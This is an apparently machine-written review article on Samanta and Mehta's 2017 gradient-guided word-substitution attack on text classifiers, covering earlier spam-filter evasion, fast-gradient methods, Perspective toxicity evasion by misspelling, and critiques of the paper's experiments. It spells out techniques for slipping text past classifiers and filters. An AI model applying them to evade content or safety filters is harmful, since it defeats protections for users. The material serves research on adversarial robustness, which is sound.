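# Samanta and Mehta's 2017 word-level attack on text classifiers

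## Attacks on text classifiers before July 2017

*Towards Crafting Text Adversarial Samples* (2017), by Suranjana Samanta and Sameep Mehta of IBM's research lab in India, describes an algorithm that edits a text word by word until a classifier puts it in the wrong category. Samanta and Mehta tested it on film reviews, which the classifier sorted into positive and negative, and on tweets, which it sorted by the author's gender. They wanted the edits to preserve the text's meaning as far as possible, so that a human reader would not notice them.

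Since about 2013, researchers had been fooling image classifiers with changes to pixels too small to see, and Samanta and Mehta took their mathematics from that work. Spammers had been fooling text classifiers for a decade before that work began, and several of the tricks in the 2017 algorithm closely resemble theirs.

### Classifiers, gradients and adversarial examples

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "spam" or "legitimate", to a piece of text. Its builders train it on texts whose labels they already know. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model to lower the loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are.

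An adversarial example, which Samanta and Mehta call an "adversarial sample", is an input that someone has altered so that the model gets it wrong, although a person would still give it the original label. This last condition matters a great deal for text. If someone rewrites a glowing review as a hostile one, the classifier is right to call it negative, and the attack has failed.

A white-box attack uses the model's internals, while a black-box attack uses only its outputs. The most useful quantity for a white-box attacker is the gradient, which measures how fast the loss changes as each part of the input changes. The attacker can use it to work out which way to change each part of the input to make the model more wrong.

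Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-line recipe for images, the fast gradient sign method:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

Here $x$ is the image as a list of pixel values, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the model's internal numbers, $J$ the loss and $\epsilon$ a small constant. The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient, which determines whether the method brightens or darkens each pixel. It then shifts all the pixels at once (Carlini and Wagner, 2016, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*). In the best-known demonstration, GoogLeNet, Google's image classifier, classified an altered photograph of a panda as a gibbon. The $\epsilon$ was 0.007, which matches the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record.

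Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such a small change can have an effect by using a simple linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Changing every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the total by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ is the number of inputs. An image has many pixels, so the total can change a lot even though no pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$. They hypothesize that neural networks behave enough like this linear model for the same reasoning to apply.

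### Why the method fails on text

A neural text classifier represents each word as a vector (a list of coordinates), and the loss has a gradient with respect to those coordinates. An attacker can use this gradient to shift the vector, just as with the pixels of an image. A changed pixel is still valid if its value stays between 0 and 255, but a shifted vector has to be turned back into a word. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues point out in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) that the vocabulary fills only a finite set of points. A slightly shifted vector will almost never land on one of them.

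In *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2017) tried the fast gradient sign method on a classifier that processes text one character at a time. They used a short description of a Suzuki motorcycle, which the classifier had correctly labeled "means of transportation". The method changed the label to "company", but the altered text began with "bgaaeaTheaSuzukicDR-Z400aisaaadualepurposec". When they altered only the characters with the largest gradients, they got phrases like "purboce matorcycleb", which readers can decode but would easily notice.

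If an attacker uses only real words, the smallest possible edit is a single word, which can be enough to reverse a sentence's meaning. Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) give an example in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*. Perspective, a Google tool that scores comments for toxicity, gave "It's stupid and wrong" a score of 89% and "It's not stupid and wrong" 83%. The added "not" withdraws the insult, but it lowered the score by only six percentage points. An attacker who modifies an image can keep $\epsilon$ small and be fairly confident that a person will see the same picture. Changing only a few words gives no such assurance, so someone attacking a text classifier needs a separate reason to believe that the label still holds.

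### Spam filters

Spammers had a commercial interest in this problem, since a disguised advertisement still had to persuade people to buy. In the early 2000s, they mostly faced naive Bayes filters, which treat an email as a bag of words. Each word raises or lowers the email's spam score according to how much more or less often it appears in spam than in legitimate mail, and the filter blocks the email if the total passes a threshold.

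Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, worked out the best strategy against such a filter for an adversary who knows everything about it, later called a white-box attacker. Each possible change to the email has a cost and lowers the score by a known amount, so the adversary looks for the set of changes with the lowest total cost that brings the score under the threshold. Their table of notation calls a word's share of the score its "contribution", the term Samanta and Mehta used in 2017 for a similar quantity.

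Dalvi and colleagues tested the strategy on a collection with 481 spam emails, 94 of which the filter missed when they were unaltered. An adversary who could add up to 20 words to each email got all 481 through. A second adversary could only replace words with synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database, because spammers want to preserve the "semantic content" of their messages. This adversary got 408 through. Dalvi and colleagues counted the filter's errors but assumed without checking that the synonyms kept the meaning.

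Full knowledge of the filter was an unrealistic assumption, Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, objected in 2005. They asked how far a spammer could get with less. With no access at all, the spammer can compare public word lists and pick words that are common in ordinary English but rare in spam. With the best such list, 112 added words were enough to get half of the blocked spam past a naive Bayes filter. (Random dictionary words backfired. So much spam already contained them that they made an email look worse.)

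A spammer who can send test messages and see which ones the filter blocks does much better. The spammer starts from one legitimate and one spam message, and changes words until two versions differ by a single word but only one is blocked. The spammer then adds a word to the blocked version, and if the message gets through, the word is a good one. About 3,000 test messages cut the number of added words from 112 to 59, and about 62,000 cut it to 29. All of these attacks leave the original message untouched, so there is little doubt that its meaning survives. They do add a block of irrelevant words, although Lowd and Meek note that a spammer could work them into plausible paragraphs.

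Added words also give a filter something to look for. For that reason Karlberger, Bayler and colleagues, in *Exploiting Redundancy in Natural Language to Penetrate Bayesian Spam Filters*, went back to synonyms in 2007 and automated the whole procedure. Their program worked as follows:

- It looked up the spam probability of every word in an email, using a filter that they had trained themselves as a stand-in for the victim's.
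- For each word above a set threshold, it fetched synonyms from WordNet, after checking the word's part of speech and trying to work out which of its senses the email intended.
- It put in the synonym with the lowest spam probability, or in one variant a random one.

Out of 100 spam emails, the filter DSPAM missed 25 before synonym substitution and 53 after it. Gmail, which did not rely on words alone, missed 15 before and 23 after. The substitutions were meant to preserve meaning, but Karlberger and colleagues acknowledged that they often did not. The program's suggestions included "nexus" for "link", "locomote" for "go" and "stymie" for "embarrass". Any attack that uses synonyms has this problem, because a synonym can have the right part of speech and roughly the right meaning but still be a word that nobody would use in that context.

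### Film reviews, tweets and toxic comments

In April 2016 Papernot and colleagues applied the gradient-based approach to text. They attacked a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one step at a time, that classified film reviews as positive or negative. Their white-box attack picks a word in the review and computes whether each of the 128 coordinates of that word's vector should go up or down to weaken the current label. It can't move the coordinates freely, so it searches a 10,000-word dictionary for the word that lies most nearly in that direction and substitutes it. It repeats this with other words until the label flips.

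This worked on all 2,000 training reviews, with an average of about 9 words changed in a 71-word review. Papernot and colleagues did not try to keep the text readable, and left grammar and meaning to future work. The one altered review they print reads "Excellent wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night", where "Excellent" has replaced "I". A person would probably still call that negative, so it may pass as an adversarial example, but no one would take it for ordinary English. Their procedure also doesn't specify which word to attack first, and a better order might well have required fewer changes.

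Reddy and Knight's main concern in *Obfuscating Gender in Social Media Writing* (November 2016) was meaning. They wanted to protect people from software that guesses an author's gender from tweets or Yelp reviews. Their program had no access to the classifier, so it used a separate set of labelled texts, similar to the classifier's training data, to estimate how strongly each word was associated with each gender. When a word was associated with the wrong gender, the program looked for words that were used similarly but were more strongly associated with the desired gender, and chose the one that best fitted the neighbouring words.

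Most of the replacements looked harmless to Reddy and Knight, but some were not, such as "Plano" for "Lafayette" and "paninis" for "burgers". They relied on their own quick inspection and said that a proper evaluation would need human judges. It is also questionable whether this counts as an adversarial attack, because, as Hosseini and colleagues observe, a human reader of the altered tweet may also guess the new gender, which is what a user seeking privacy would want.

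In February 2017, Hosseini and colleagues looked for ways to lower the toxicity score that Perspective gave an abusive comment while keeping the comment abusive to a human reader. They typed sample insults into its public demonstration page and altered the offensive words, seeing only the score. Misspelling "idiot" as "idiiot" lowered one sentence's score from 84% to 20%, and putting a full stop inside "stupid" lowered another's from 86% to 2%. Readers can still understand the insults, but they can also see the tampering, and Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that a spelling checker would catch much of it.

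### Liang et al. and what remained to be done

The attack closest to Samanta and Mehta's came out in April 2017, three months before theirs. Liang and colleagues had shown that the fast gradient sign method turns text into gibberish, but they noticed that it discards the size of the gradient, which indicates how much each part of the input matters to the result. So they used gradients to find the important phrases and then edited those phrases by other means. Their white-box attack needed both the model and its training set. The model sorted encyclopedia-style descriptions into 14 classes, and the attacker could choose which wrong class to aim for.

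"Deep Text Classification Can Be Fooled" describes three ways to attack a classifier by editing text. The attacker can insert phrases typical of the target class near the phrases that support the correct one. Inserting the word "historic" once made the classifier label a stock exchange as a building instead of a company, with 88.6% confidence. The attacker can also misspell important words. Changing "film" to "flim" made the classifier label a film as a company. The third method is to remove an inessential adjective or adverb. Removing "British" from "seven-part British television series" cut the classifier's confidence in the correct class from 95.5% to 60.5%.

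Liang and colleagues required that an altered text keep its original meaning for a human observer, and they tested this with readers, which earlier work on synonym swapping had not done. They gave 23 students 20 texts each, half of them altered. The students chose the right class for 94.8% of the altered texts and 94.2% of the originals. They also marked 240 places where they suspected tampering, but only 12 of these had actually been altered. This is decent evidence that readers still assign altered texts to the right class, though it rests on only ten altered texts. It is weaker evidence that the texts keep their meaning. In one printed example, the classifier labels a text about a light aircraft as film after the attack inserts an invented claim that the aircraft appeared in an American action movie. Readers will still file the text under transport, but it now contains a false claim.

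The method was also laborious, because someone had to search for suitable facts or make them up, and each text took 10 to 20 minutes. Liang and colleagues named automation as the next step.

Samanta and Mehta adopted the use of gradients to find what matters in a text, and applied the same three operations to whole words. They objected that finding the right phrases and using them depended on heuristics "which are not very clearly mentioned in the paper". They dismissed the toxicity attack because people can easily spot its edits. They instead proposed a fully automatic procedure that ranks the words and chooses the edits by explicit rules.

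They also wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, theirs was the work that aimed to produce adversarial text with as few modifications as possible while preserving as much of the meaning as possible. The sentence is garbled but seems to claim that they were first, and earlier work contradicts a claim that broad. Dalvi and colleagues had minimised the cost of synonym swaps in 2004. Karlberger and colleagues had automated such swaps, with a part-of-speech check, by 2007. Reddy and Knight had pursued the same goal on tweets eight months before Samanta and Mehta, for the task that Samanta and Mehta used as their second test. The paper's review of related work discusses none of these, nor the attack on recurrent networks.

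Papernot and colleagues had an automatic attack on neural networks that ignored meaning, while Liang and colleagues had one that took meaning into account but required a person to carry it out. None of these predecessors had combined gradient-based ranking, automatic editing and an attempt to preserve meaning in a single attack on a neural text classifier.

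## How the algorithm chooses and changes words

Samanta and Mehta set out their procedure in 19 lines of pseudo-code, as Algorithm 1. It takes a text and a trained classifier and goes through these steps:

1. Run the classifier on the text and note the label.
2. Give every word in the text a contribution score, which measures how strongly the word supports that label, and rank the words from highest to lowest.
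3. Go to the next word in the ranking. If it is an adverb and its score is "considerably high", delete it.
4. Otherwise, build a candidate pool for the word and pick the candidate with the lowest contribution score. If the word is an adjective and the candidate is an adverb, insert the candidate in front of the word. In every other case, put the candidate in the word's place.
5. Run the classifier again. Stop if the label has changed, and return to step 3 if it hasn't.

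The contribution score has two versions, a slow one that measures a word's effect directly and a fast one that estimates it.

### Scoring a word by deleting it

The slow version compares the classifier's output with and without the word. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, had already scored words by deletion in order to explain a network's decisions. In Samanta and Mehta's version, $s$ is the text, $s_{-w}$ is the text without the word $w$, and $p(y \mid s)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to label $y$:

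$$C(w) = \begin{cases} p(y_i \mid s) - p(y_i \mid s_{-w}) & \text{if the label stays } y_i \text{ without } w \\ p(y_i \mid s) + p(y_j \mid s_{-w}) & \text{if the label changes to } y_j \text{ without } w \end{cases}$$

Suppose the classifier gives a review a 90% probability of being positive. If deleting the word "superb" lowers that probability to 70%, the word scores 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. If deleting it lowers the probability to 40%, the label flips to negative, which now has a probability of 60%, and the word scores 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5. In a two-class task, a word scores at most 0.5 if its deletion leaves the label unchanged and at least 1 if its deletion flips the label, so words that flip the label always rank higher.

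With two classes, the second line equals the drop in probability plus one. A deletion that flips the label always causes a larger drop than one that doesn't, so the drop alone would produce the same ranking. The extra term can only change the order when there are three or more classes, and Samanta and Mehta worked with two.

Scores can also be negative. Li and colleagues found that their classifier did better on the positive sentence "skip work to see it at the first opportunity" after they erased "skip". Such a word already pushes the classifier towards the wrong label, so an attacker has no reason to delete it, and it ranks near the bottom.

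Deletion requires running the classifier once for every word in the text, which Samanta and Mehta considered too slow for reviews several paragraphs long.

### Estimating the score from the gradient

The fast version is the negative gradient of the loss:

$$C(w) = -\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_w}$$

Here $J$ is the loss with respect to the current label and $x_w$ is the number of times $w$ occurs in the text. The classifier's input is a list of word counts, with one entry for every word in the vocabulary, so each word has a single gradient. One backward pass, which works back from the loss to the inputs, computes all the gradients. Words with a count of zero also have gradients, because adding them to the text would change the loss. The algorithm can therefore score the candidates in step 4 without trying each one in the text.

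Samanta and Mehta took the idea from the fast gradient sign method, and justify it by saying that the negative gradient is the adjustment to the input that would lower the loss. It is easier to see why the score works by asking what an edit does to the loss. If the count of each word $v$ changes by a small amount $\delta_v$, then

$$J(x + \delta) \approx J(x) + \sum_v \delta_v \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_v}$$

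Deleting one occurrence of $w$ lowers its count by 1, which changes the loss by about $-\partial J / \partial x_w$, or $C(w)$. So the fast score estimates how much the loss would rise if the word were gone. Inserting a new word $p$ raises its count by 1 and changes the loss by about $-C(p)$. Replacing $w$ with $p$ does both:

$$\Delta J \approx C(w) - C(p)$$

The attacker wants to raise the loss as far as possible, so the algorithm starts with the highest-scoring word $w$ in the text and picks the lowest-scoring candidate $p$.

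Samanta and Mehta don't give this derivation, but other papers use similar reasoning. *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (2018) uses a gradient to simulate removing a word. *HotFlip* (2017) describes an attack that swaps single characters and chooses the swaps using the same difference between two gradients. According to *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), the alternative would be to run the model on every possible swap.

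Two 2018 papers differ on how good the estimate is. In the experiments of *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, a gradient-based score selected the same words for removal as an exhaustive search. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, by Lei, Wu and colleagues, argues that the approximation only holds close to the original input, that even a synonym can be some distance away, and that this explains the poor performance of earlier gradient-based attacks on text. Word counts have the same problem, because a count can't change by less than one.

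### A small example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a simple classifier adds up the weights of the words in a text to get a total $z$, and calculates the probability of "positive" as $1/(1+e^{-z})$. If the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, a word's fast score is its weight multiplied by the probability of "negative". The text "The story was really good" has a total of 2.2, which gives a probability of 90% for "positive" and 10% for "negative". Each word's fast score is therefore a tenth of its weight.

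| Word | Where it comes from | Weight | Fast score | Score by deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | the text | 1.5 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| really | the text | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| story | the text | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| the, was | the text | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| nice | candidate for "good" | 0.8 | 0.08 | |
| god | candidate for "good" | 0.1 | 0.01 | |
| decent | candidate for "good" | −0.5 | −0.05 | |

The algorithm starts with "good". The lowest-scoring candidate is "decent", so the text becomes "The story was really decent". The formula predicts that the loss will rise by 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20, but it rises by 0.49 because the loss gets steeper as the probability of the positive label falls. That probability is now only 55%, but the label is still positive.

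The next word is "really", an adverb. If its score of 0.04 counts as considerably high, the algorithm deletes it. The deletion lowers the probability to 45%, which flips the label. The final text, "The story was decent", is still mild praise, so it is a successful adversarial example.

Whether "really" passes the test may depend on when the algorithm computes the word's score. The first edit raises the probability of "negative" from 10% to 45%, and rescoring "really" at that point would raise its score from 0.04 to 0.18. Algorithm 1 scores and ranks the words once, before any edits, so it would use 0.04. Samanta and Mehta don't say whether they rescore the candidates as the text changes.

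### The candidate pool

The pool for a word begins with its synonyms. For "good" in "The movie was good", Samanta and Mehta suggest "nice" and "decent". They also add typos, but only those that are real words, such as "god" and "goods". Other typos would alert a spelling checker, and too many of them could make the text meaningless. It is less clear that the restriction helps human readers, who can probably recover "good" from "goood" more easily than from "god".

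The most original part of the pool is the genre keywords. These are words that signal one class across all reviews but the opposite class within one film genre. To find them, Samanta and Mehta look for words that occur often in reviews of one class and rarely in reviews of the other. They do this for the whole collection, which gives a set $\delta_j$ for each class $j$, and then separately within each genre $k$, which gives a set $\delta_{i,k}$ for each class $i$. If a review of genre $k$ currently has label $i$, and $j$ is the other label, the pool $P$ grows as follows:

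$$P \leftarrow P \cup (\delta_j \cap \delta_{i,k})$$

Samanta and Mehta give the example of "The movie was hilarious", which is praise for a comedy but a complaint about a horror film. Suppose the classifier has correctly labelled a review of a horror film as negative. "Hilarious" goes into the pool if it is typical of positive reviews in general but of negative reviews of horror films. A reader who knows the film is meant to be frightening will take the word as another complaint, while a classifier that ignores genre will treat it as evidence of a positive review. The word would not enter the pool for a positive review of a comedy, because it supports the existing label both in general and within that genre.

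Using genre keywords is a clever way to find words that a classifier and a human reader are likely to interpret differently, and it explains why Samanta and Mehta say their method works best on data with sub-categories. However, the keywords are chosen by frequency, and a word can be common in positive reviews of comedies without being a compliment. The keywords also depend only on the review's label and genre, so the same ones are available for every word in the review. Unlike a synonym, a genre keyword may be unrelated in meaning to the word it replaces.

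### Deleting, inserting and replacing

The algorithm tries deletion first, and only for adverbs. Samanta and Mehta reason that adverbs add emphasis and that a sentence often remains grammatical without them. This works for "really" and "very", but deleting other adverbs can reverse a sentence's meaning. Santorini's *Part-of-Speech Tagging Guidelines for the Penn Treebank Project* (1990), the standard guide to a widely used tagging scheme, puts "not", "n't" and "never" in the same category as "quite" and "very". In a negative review that calls a film "not good", the word "not" could easily have a high contribution score. Deleting it would turn the complaint into praise, so a change of label would be correct. Samanta and Mehta mention no exception for negation.

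If the deletion rule doesn't apply, the algorithm picks the lowest-scoring candidate and inserts it if the candidate is an adverb and the word in the text is an adjective. Since synonyms of adjectives are usually adjectives, most of the inserted adverbs probably come from the genre keywords. The original adjective stays, so the expected rise in the loss is only $-C(p)$, and the edit helps the attacker only if the adverb's score is negative. If the classifier receives only word counts, the adverb's position doesn't affect the prediction, and putting it before the adjective only helps human readers.

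The example that Samanta and Mehta use to motivate insertion doesn't fit their algorithm. They say that "The movie was fair" could be either positive or negative, but that "The movie was extremely fair" means that the film was poor. If "extremely" has little effect on the classifier, they argue, the new sentence is adversarial. This insertion changes the meaning but not the prediction. Algorithm 1 is supposed to do the reverse, and it chooses the candidate that should affect the prediction most.

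In all remaining cases the algorithm replaces the word with the candidate. If the candidate is a genre keyword, it must have the same part of speech as the word it replaces; otherwise the algorithm moves on to the next best candidate. Samanta and Mehta include this condition in their explanation but not in the pseudo-code. It doesn't cover synonyms or typos, so the algorithm would allow "The movie was god", where a noun replaces an adjective.

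### Safeguards and missing details

Samanta and Mehta rely on these restrictions, together with a small number of edits, to keep the meaning and grammar intact. The restrictions limit which edits the algorithm may try, but it never checks the resulting sentence and rejects an edit for being ungrammatical or changing the meaning. They did compute a semantic similarity score, but they used it to evaluate the finished texts.

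Anyone who wanted to reproduce the attack would also have to settle several questions that the 2017 paper leaves open:

- How high does an adverb's score have to be to count as "considerably high"?
- Where do the synonyms come from, and how does the program generate typos?
- How common must a word be in one class, and how rare in the other, to become a keyword?
- Which program identifies the parts of speech?
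- If a word occurs several times, does an edit affect one occurrence or all of them? With word counts as inputs, they all share one score.
- What happens if a word has no usable candidates, or if the algorithm reaches the end of the ranking and the label still hasn't changed? The loop in the pseudo-code has no other way to stop, although Samanta and Mehta acknowledge that some texts can't be converted.

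Some of these choices could make a big difference. A low threshold for adverbs, for instance, would make the attack delete far more words. The omissions are also a little awkward because Samanta and Mehta complain about the heuristics of Liang and colleagues. In 2018, Samanta and Mehta published a six-page conference paper on the subject, *Generating Adversarial Text Samples*.

### Why the result may not be the smallest edit

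Samanta and Mehta write that because they take the words in order of contribution, they craft their examples "in the least possible changes using the idea of greedy method". A greedy method makes the choice that looks best at each step and never revises it. This often keeps the number of edits low, but it doesn't guarantee the minimum.

The invented example above shows how it can fail. Suppose the candidates for "story" include "yarn", with a weight of −2.0 and so a fast score of −0.20. Replacing "story" with "yarn" would lower the probability of "positive" from 90% to 47.5%, which flips the label in a single edit. The formula also predicts a larger rise in the loss for this swap (0.23) than for replacing "good" with "decent" (0.20). But the algorithm chooses the word before it evaluates any candidates, so it starts with "good", which has the highest score, and makes two edits.

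Finding the true minimum is hard because edits can interact and there are many possible combinations. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) point out in *Searching for a Search Method* that if each of $W$ words has $T$ possible replacements, there are $(T+1)^W - 1$ altered texts to consider. For 20 words with four replacements each, that is about 95 trillion. Li and colleagues note that even if deletion is the only edit allowed, finding the smallest set of words that flips the label becomes intractable for long texts.

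Lei and colleagues prove that choosing the best set of replacements, given a limit on how many words may change, is NP-hard in general, so no known method can solve every case efficiently. The problem becomes easy if the gradient approximation is treated as exact, because the gains from different edits then simply add up. They also show that a greedy search reaches at least 63% of the best achievable value if each edit adds less the more edits have already been made. However, they proved that this condition holds only for two simplified kinds of neural network, and the guarantee covers how much a given number of edits can change the classifier's output, not whether the search finds the fewest edits that flip the label.

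Yoo and colleagues measured how much the search method matters. They attacked BERT, a Google language model they had trained to classify Yelp reviews, and used the same synonym rules for every search method. Two of the methods fix the order of the words in advance, as Samanta and Mehta do. A full greedy search considers every word again at each step, and a beam search also keeps several partly edited versions of the text as it goes.

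| Search method | Words changed | Average runs of the model per successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order, ranked by deletion | 6.85% | 189 |
| Fixed order, ranked by gradient | 6.16% | 55 |
| Full greedy search | 3.41% | 810 |
| Beam search (eight versions) | 3.20% | 5,546 |

On texts that all the methods successfully attacked, fixing the order meant changing roughly twice as many words as the full greedy search did. The gap was smaller on shorter film reviews, with 8.61% of words changed under the gradient ranking and 7.25% under the full greedy search. Fixing the order saves a lot of computation, and Yoo and colleagues recommend it for long texts or when time is short. The comparison with the 2017 algorithm is not exact, because they ranked words by the overall size of the gradient, ignoring its direction, and allowed only replacements.

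Some of the extra edits are unnecessary. *Iron Sharpens Iron* (2025) describes a way to remove them after a greedy attack has succeeded, by restoring the original words one at a time and keeping each restoration if the classifier still gets the text wrong. Samanta and Mehta's algorithm has no such step, and it doesn't check that an edit is likely to help. It replaces a word even when the lowest-scoring candidate supports the label more strongly than the original word does. The attack in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) avoids this because it can leave a word unchanged.

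In their conclusion, Samanta and Mehta describe the method's steps as heuristic and suggest that modifying whole sentences would be much better than working through a text one word at a time.

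## What the experiments measured and found

Samanta and Mehta tested the attack on film reviews and on tweets, and in both tests it changed the predicted label of more than half the texts. It is harder to tell whether those texts kept their meaning, because the 2017 paper reports no study with human readers. Its only evidence is an automatic similarity score and a few printed examples.

### The data and the classifiers

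The film reviews come from the IMDB dataset, a standard collection of 50,000 reviews labelled positive or negative and split evenly between training and testing. Samanta and Mehta looked up each film's genre and kept the reviews of action films, comedies and dramas. They report using 22,500 positive and 22,500 negative reviews for training and the same for testing, which is more labelled reviews than the dataset contains, so it is unclear how many they kept.

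The second dataset has 20,050 Twitter entries, each with a label for the user's gender and a confidence score for that label. Samanta and Mehta kept the 10,020 entries with a confidence of 1, and used 8,016 for training and 2,004 for testing. Each text is a tweet joined to the user's profile description. The dataset also has a third label, for brands, according to *NTDS project*, an online notebook that analyses the same data. Samanta and Mehta mention only male and female users, so they presumably left the brands out.

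For each task, Samanta and Mehta trained a convolutional neural network, which passes small filters over the word counts to detect local patterns. The networks correctly labelled 74.53% of the original test reviews and 63.43% of the original tweets, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

The accuracy on reviews is poor, even for the time. In *Effective Use of Word Order for Text Categorization with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014), a linear classifier that looked only at which words a review contained reached 88.6%, and a convolutional network that read three consecutive words at a time reached 91.6%. The best result in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (2016) was 94.1%. Filtering by genre may have left Samanta and Mehta with less training data, but their network still made more than twice as many errors as the linear classifier. Predictions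 from a network this weak are probably less confident and so easier to flip, and the attack might therefore do worse against a good network. The Twitter result is less unusual. Simple models in *NTDS project* reached 60–65% on the text, although they had to distinguish three classes.

### The TextFool baseline

Samanta and Mehta compared their attack with the method of Liang and colleagues, which they called "TextFool". They rebuilt that method from its published description and warned that their version may not be exact. The original could hardly be automated faithfully, because it relied on a person to find or invent facts to insert.

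The rebuilt version of Liang and colleagues' attack flipped only 0.64% of the film reviews. In an example from their own paper, the attack flipped a positive film review by inserting the single word "boring", but their reviews were much shorter, so each word counted for more. On Twitter, the table lists the rebuilt attack's success as 0.03, compared with 58.53 for the new attack. The 0.03 must be a fraction, meaning 3%, because 0.03% of 2,004 tweets is less than one tweet.

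The baseline's name seems to come from *textfool*, a public program that replaces words with WordNet synonyms. Samanta and Mehta cite it as following the ideas of Liang and colleagues, although according to its README it is unrelated to the Liang paper. The README lists a success rate of about 17% on the same Twitter data, several times that of the rebuilt baseline. Beating the baseline is therefore weak evidence of how the new attack compares with earlier ones.

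### The measures and the main results

Samanta and Mehta used five measures, and each leaves something out:

- **Accuracy under attack** is the share of test texts still labelled correctly after the attack has altered those it can. It takes the original label as the right answer, so a classifier gets marked wrong if it responds correctly to an edit that changes the true label, a risk that Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) also point out.
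- **The share of texts flipped** counts every change of label, including changes from a wrong label to the right one.
- **The number of edits** treats all edits as equal, so replacing "good" with "bad" counts the same as replacing it with "nice".
- **The semantic similarity score** compares the words of the two texts, without checking what either text claims.
- **Accuracy after retraining** measures whether a classifier can learn from altered texts. It only measures resistance to the attack if someone attacks the retrained classifier again.

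The table shows the results before retraining.

| | Accuracy before | Accuracy under attack | Texts flipped | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, with genre keywords | 74.53% | 32.55% | 90.64% | 0.9164 |
| IMDB, without genre keywords | 74.53% | 57.31% | 42.76% | 0.9732 |
| IMDB, TextFool | 74.53% | 74.13% | 0.64% | not given |
| Twitter, new attack | 63.43% | 50.10% | 58.53% | 0.972 |
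| Twitter, TextFool | 63.43% | 63.23% | about 3% | 0.99 |

Genre keywords more than doubled the share of reviews that the attack flipped. In Samanta and Mehta's plot of flipped reviews against number of edits, the curve with keywords is higher throughout. Average similarity was lower with keywords, as one would expect, since the replacements need not be synonyms. However, the two averages cover different sets of reviews because Samanta and Mehta scored only the successful attacks. The reviews that flipped without keywords were probably easier to flip and needed fewer edits.

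Samanta and Mehta describe no sub-categories for the tweets. If they used none, synonyms and typos were enough to flip 58.53% of them.

### Why 90.64% flipped still leaves 32.55% correct

The IMDB figures seem inconsistent at first. If the attack flipped 90.64% of the reviews the classifier had classified correctly, accuracy should have dropped to about 7%.

The likely explanation is that Samanta and Mehta also attacked reviews that the classifier had already got wrong. Algorithm 1 starts from the predicted label and never asks whether it is correct. With only two classes, flipping a wrong label makes it right. Let $a$ be the percentage of all reviews that went from right to wrong, and $b$ the percentage that went from wrong to right. Then

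$$a + b = 90.64 \qquad a - b = 74.53 - 32.55 = 41.98$$

which gives $a \approx 66.3$ and $b \approx 24.3$. The same calculation works for the other two tests of the new attack. Samanta and Mehta don't report any of the following figures, which are inferences from their tables.

| | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Accuracy if the attack had left wrongly labelled texts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, with genre keywords | 66.3% | 24.3% | 8.2% |
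| IMDB, without genre keywords | 30.0% | 12.8% | 44.5% |
| Twitter | 35.9% | 22.6% | 27.5% |

If this is right, the published accuracies understate the damage the attack could do. A real attacker would have no reason to correct the classifier's mistakes, and leaving those mistakes alone could have cut accuracy on the IMDB film reviews to about 8%. However, the share of texts flipped overstates the number of adversarial examples, because more than a quarter of the flips on IMDB and well over a third on Twitter changed a wrong classification to the right one.

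### What the similarity score can detect

Samanta and Mehta computed similarity with spaCy, an open-source library for processing text. By default, it represents a text by the average of its word vectors, and the score is the cosine of the angle between two such averages:

$$\bar v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i \qquad \text{score} = \frac{\bar v \cdot \bar v'}{\lVert \bar v \rVert \, \lVert \bar v' \rVert}$$

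A score of 1 means the averages point in the same direction. Word order does not affect the score. The spaCy documentation warns that two texts with the same words but different meanings can score higher than two texts that express the same meaning in different words.

Averaging also dilutes each edit. Suppose that every word vector has length $L$ and that the attack replaces $k$ of the $n$ words. The average moves furthest if each new vector points in exactly the opposite direction to the old one, and even then it moves by only $2kL/n$. As long as that is less than the length of the original average, the score can't fall below

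$$\sqrt{1 - \left(\frac{2kL}{n\lVert \bar v \rVert}\right)^2}$$

The average IMDB review has 239 words. If, for illustration, the average vector is half as long as a single word's vector, replacing five words leaves the score at 0.996 or higher whatever the new words are, even though five words can easily reverse a reviewer's verdict.

Real opposites lower the score even less, because their vectors tend to be close together. Models usually learn word vectors from the contexts words appear in, and "good" and "bad" can describe the same things. In the baseline model of *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, "bad" was the third-closest word to "good", behind "great" and "decent". If spaCy's vectors were equally close, changing "good" to "bad" five times in the same review would leave a score above 0.999.

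So a high score is weak evidence that a text has kept its meaning. The reported score of 0.9164 looks more like a sign of heavy editing than of preserved meaning. Under the same assumptions, a 239-word review scores that low only if the attack replaces at least 24 words, and as low as 0.9732 only if it replaces at least 14. These figures are rough because the published scores are averages over reviews of many lengths, and a short review needs fewer edits to reach the same score.

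### The printed examples

Samanta and Mehta print three texts altered by their attack. The first is a positive review of a vampire film, in which the attack made three changes to 63 words:

- "a real winner" became "a real whiner";
- "an interesting 2 hours" became "an 2 hours";
- "vicious blood suckers" became "horrible blood suckers".

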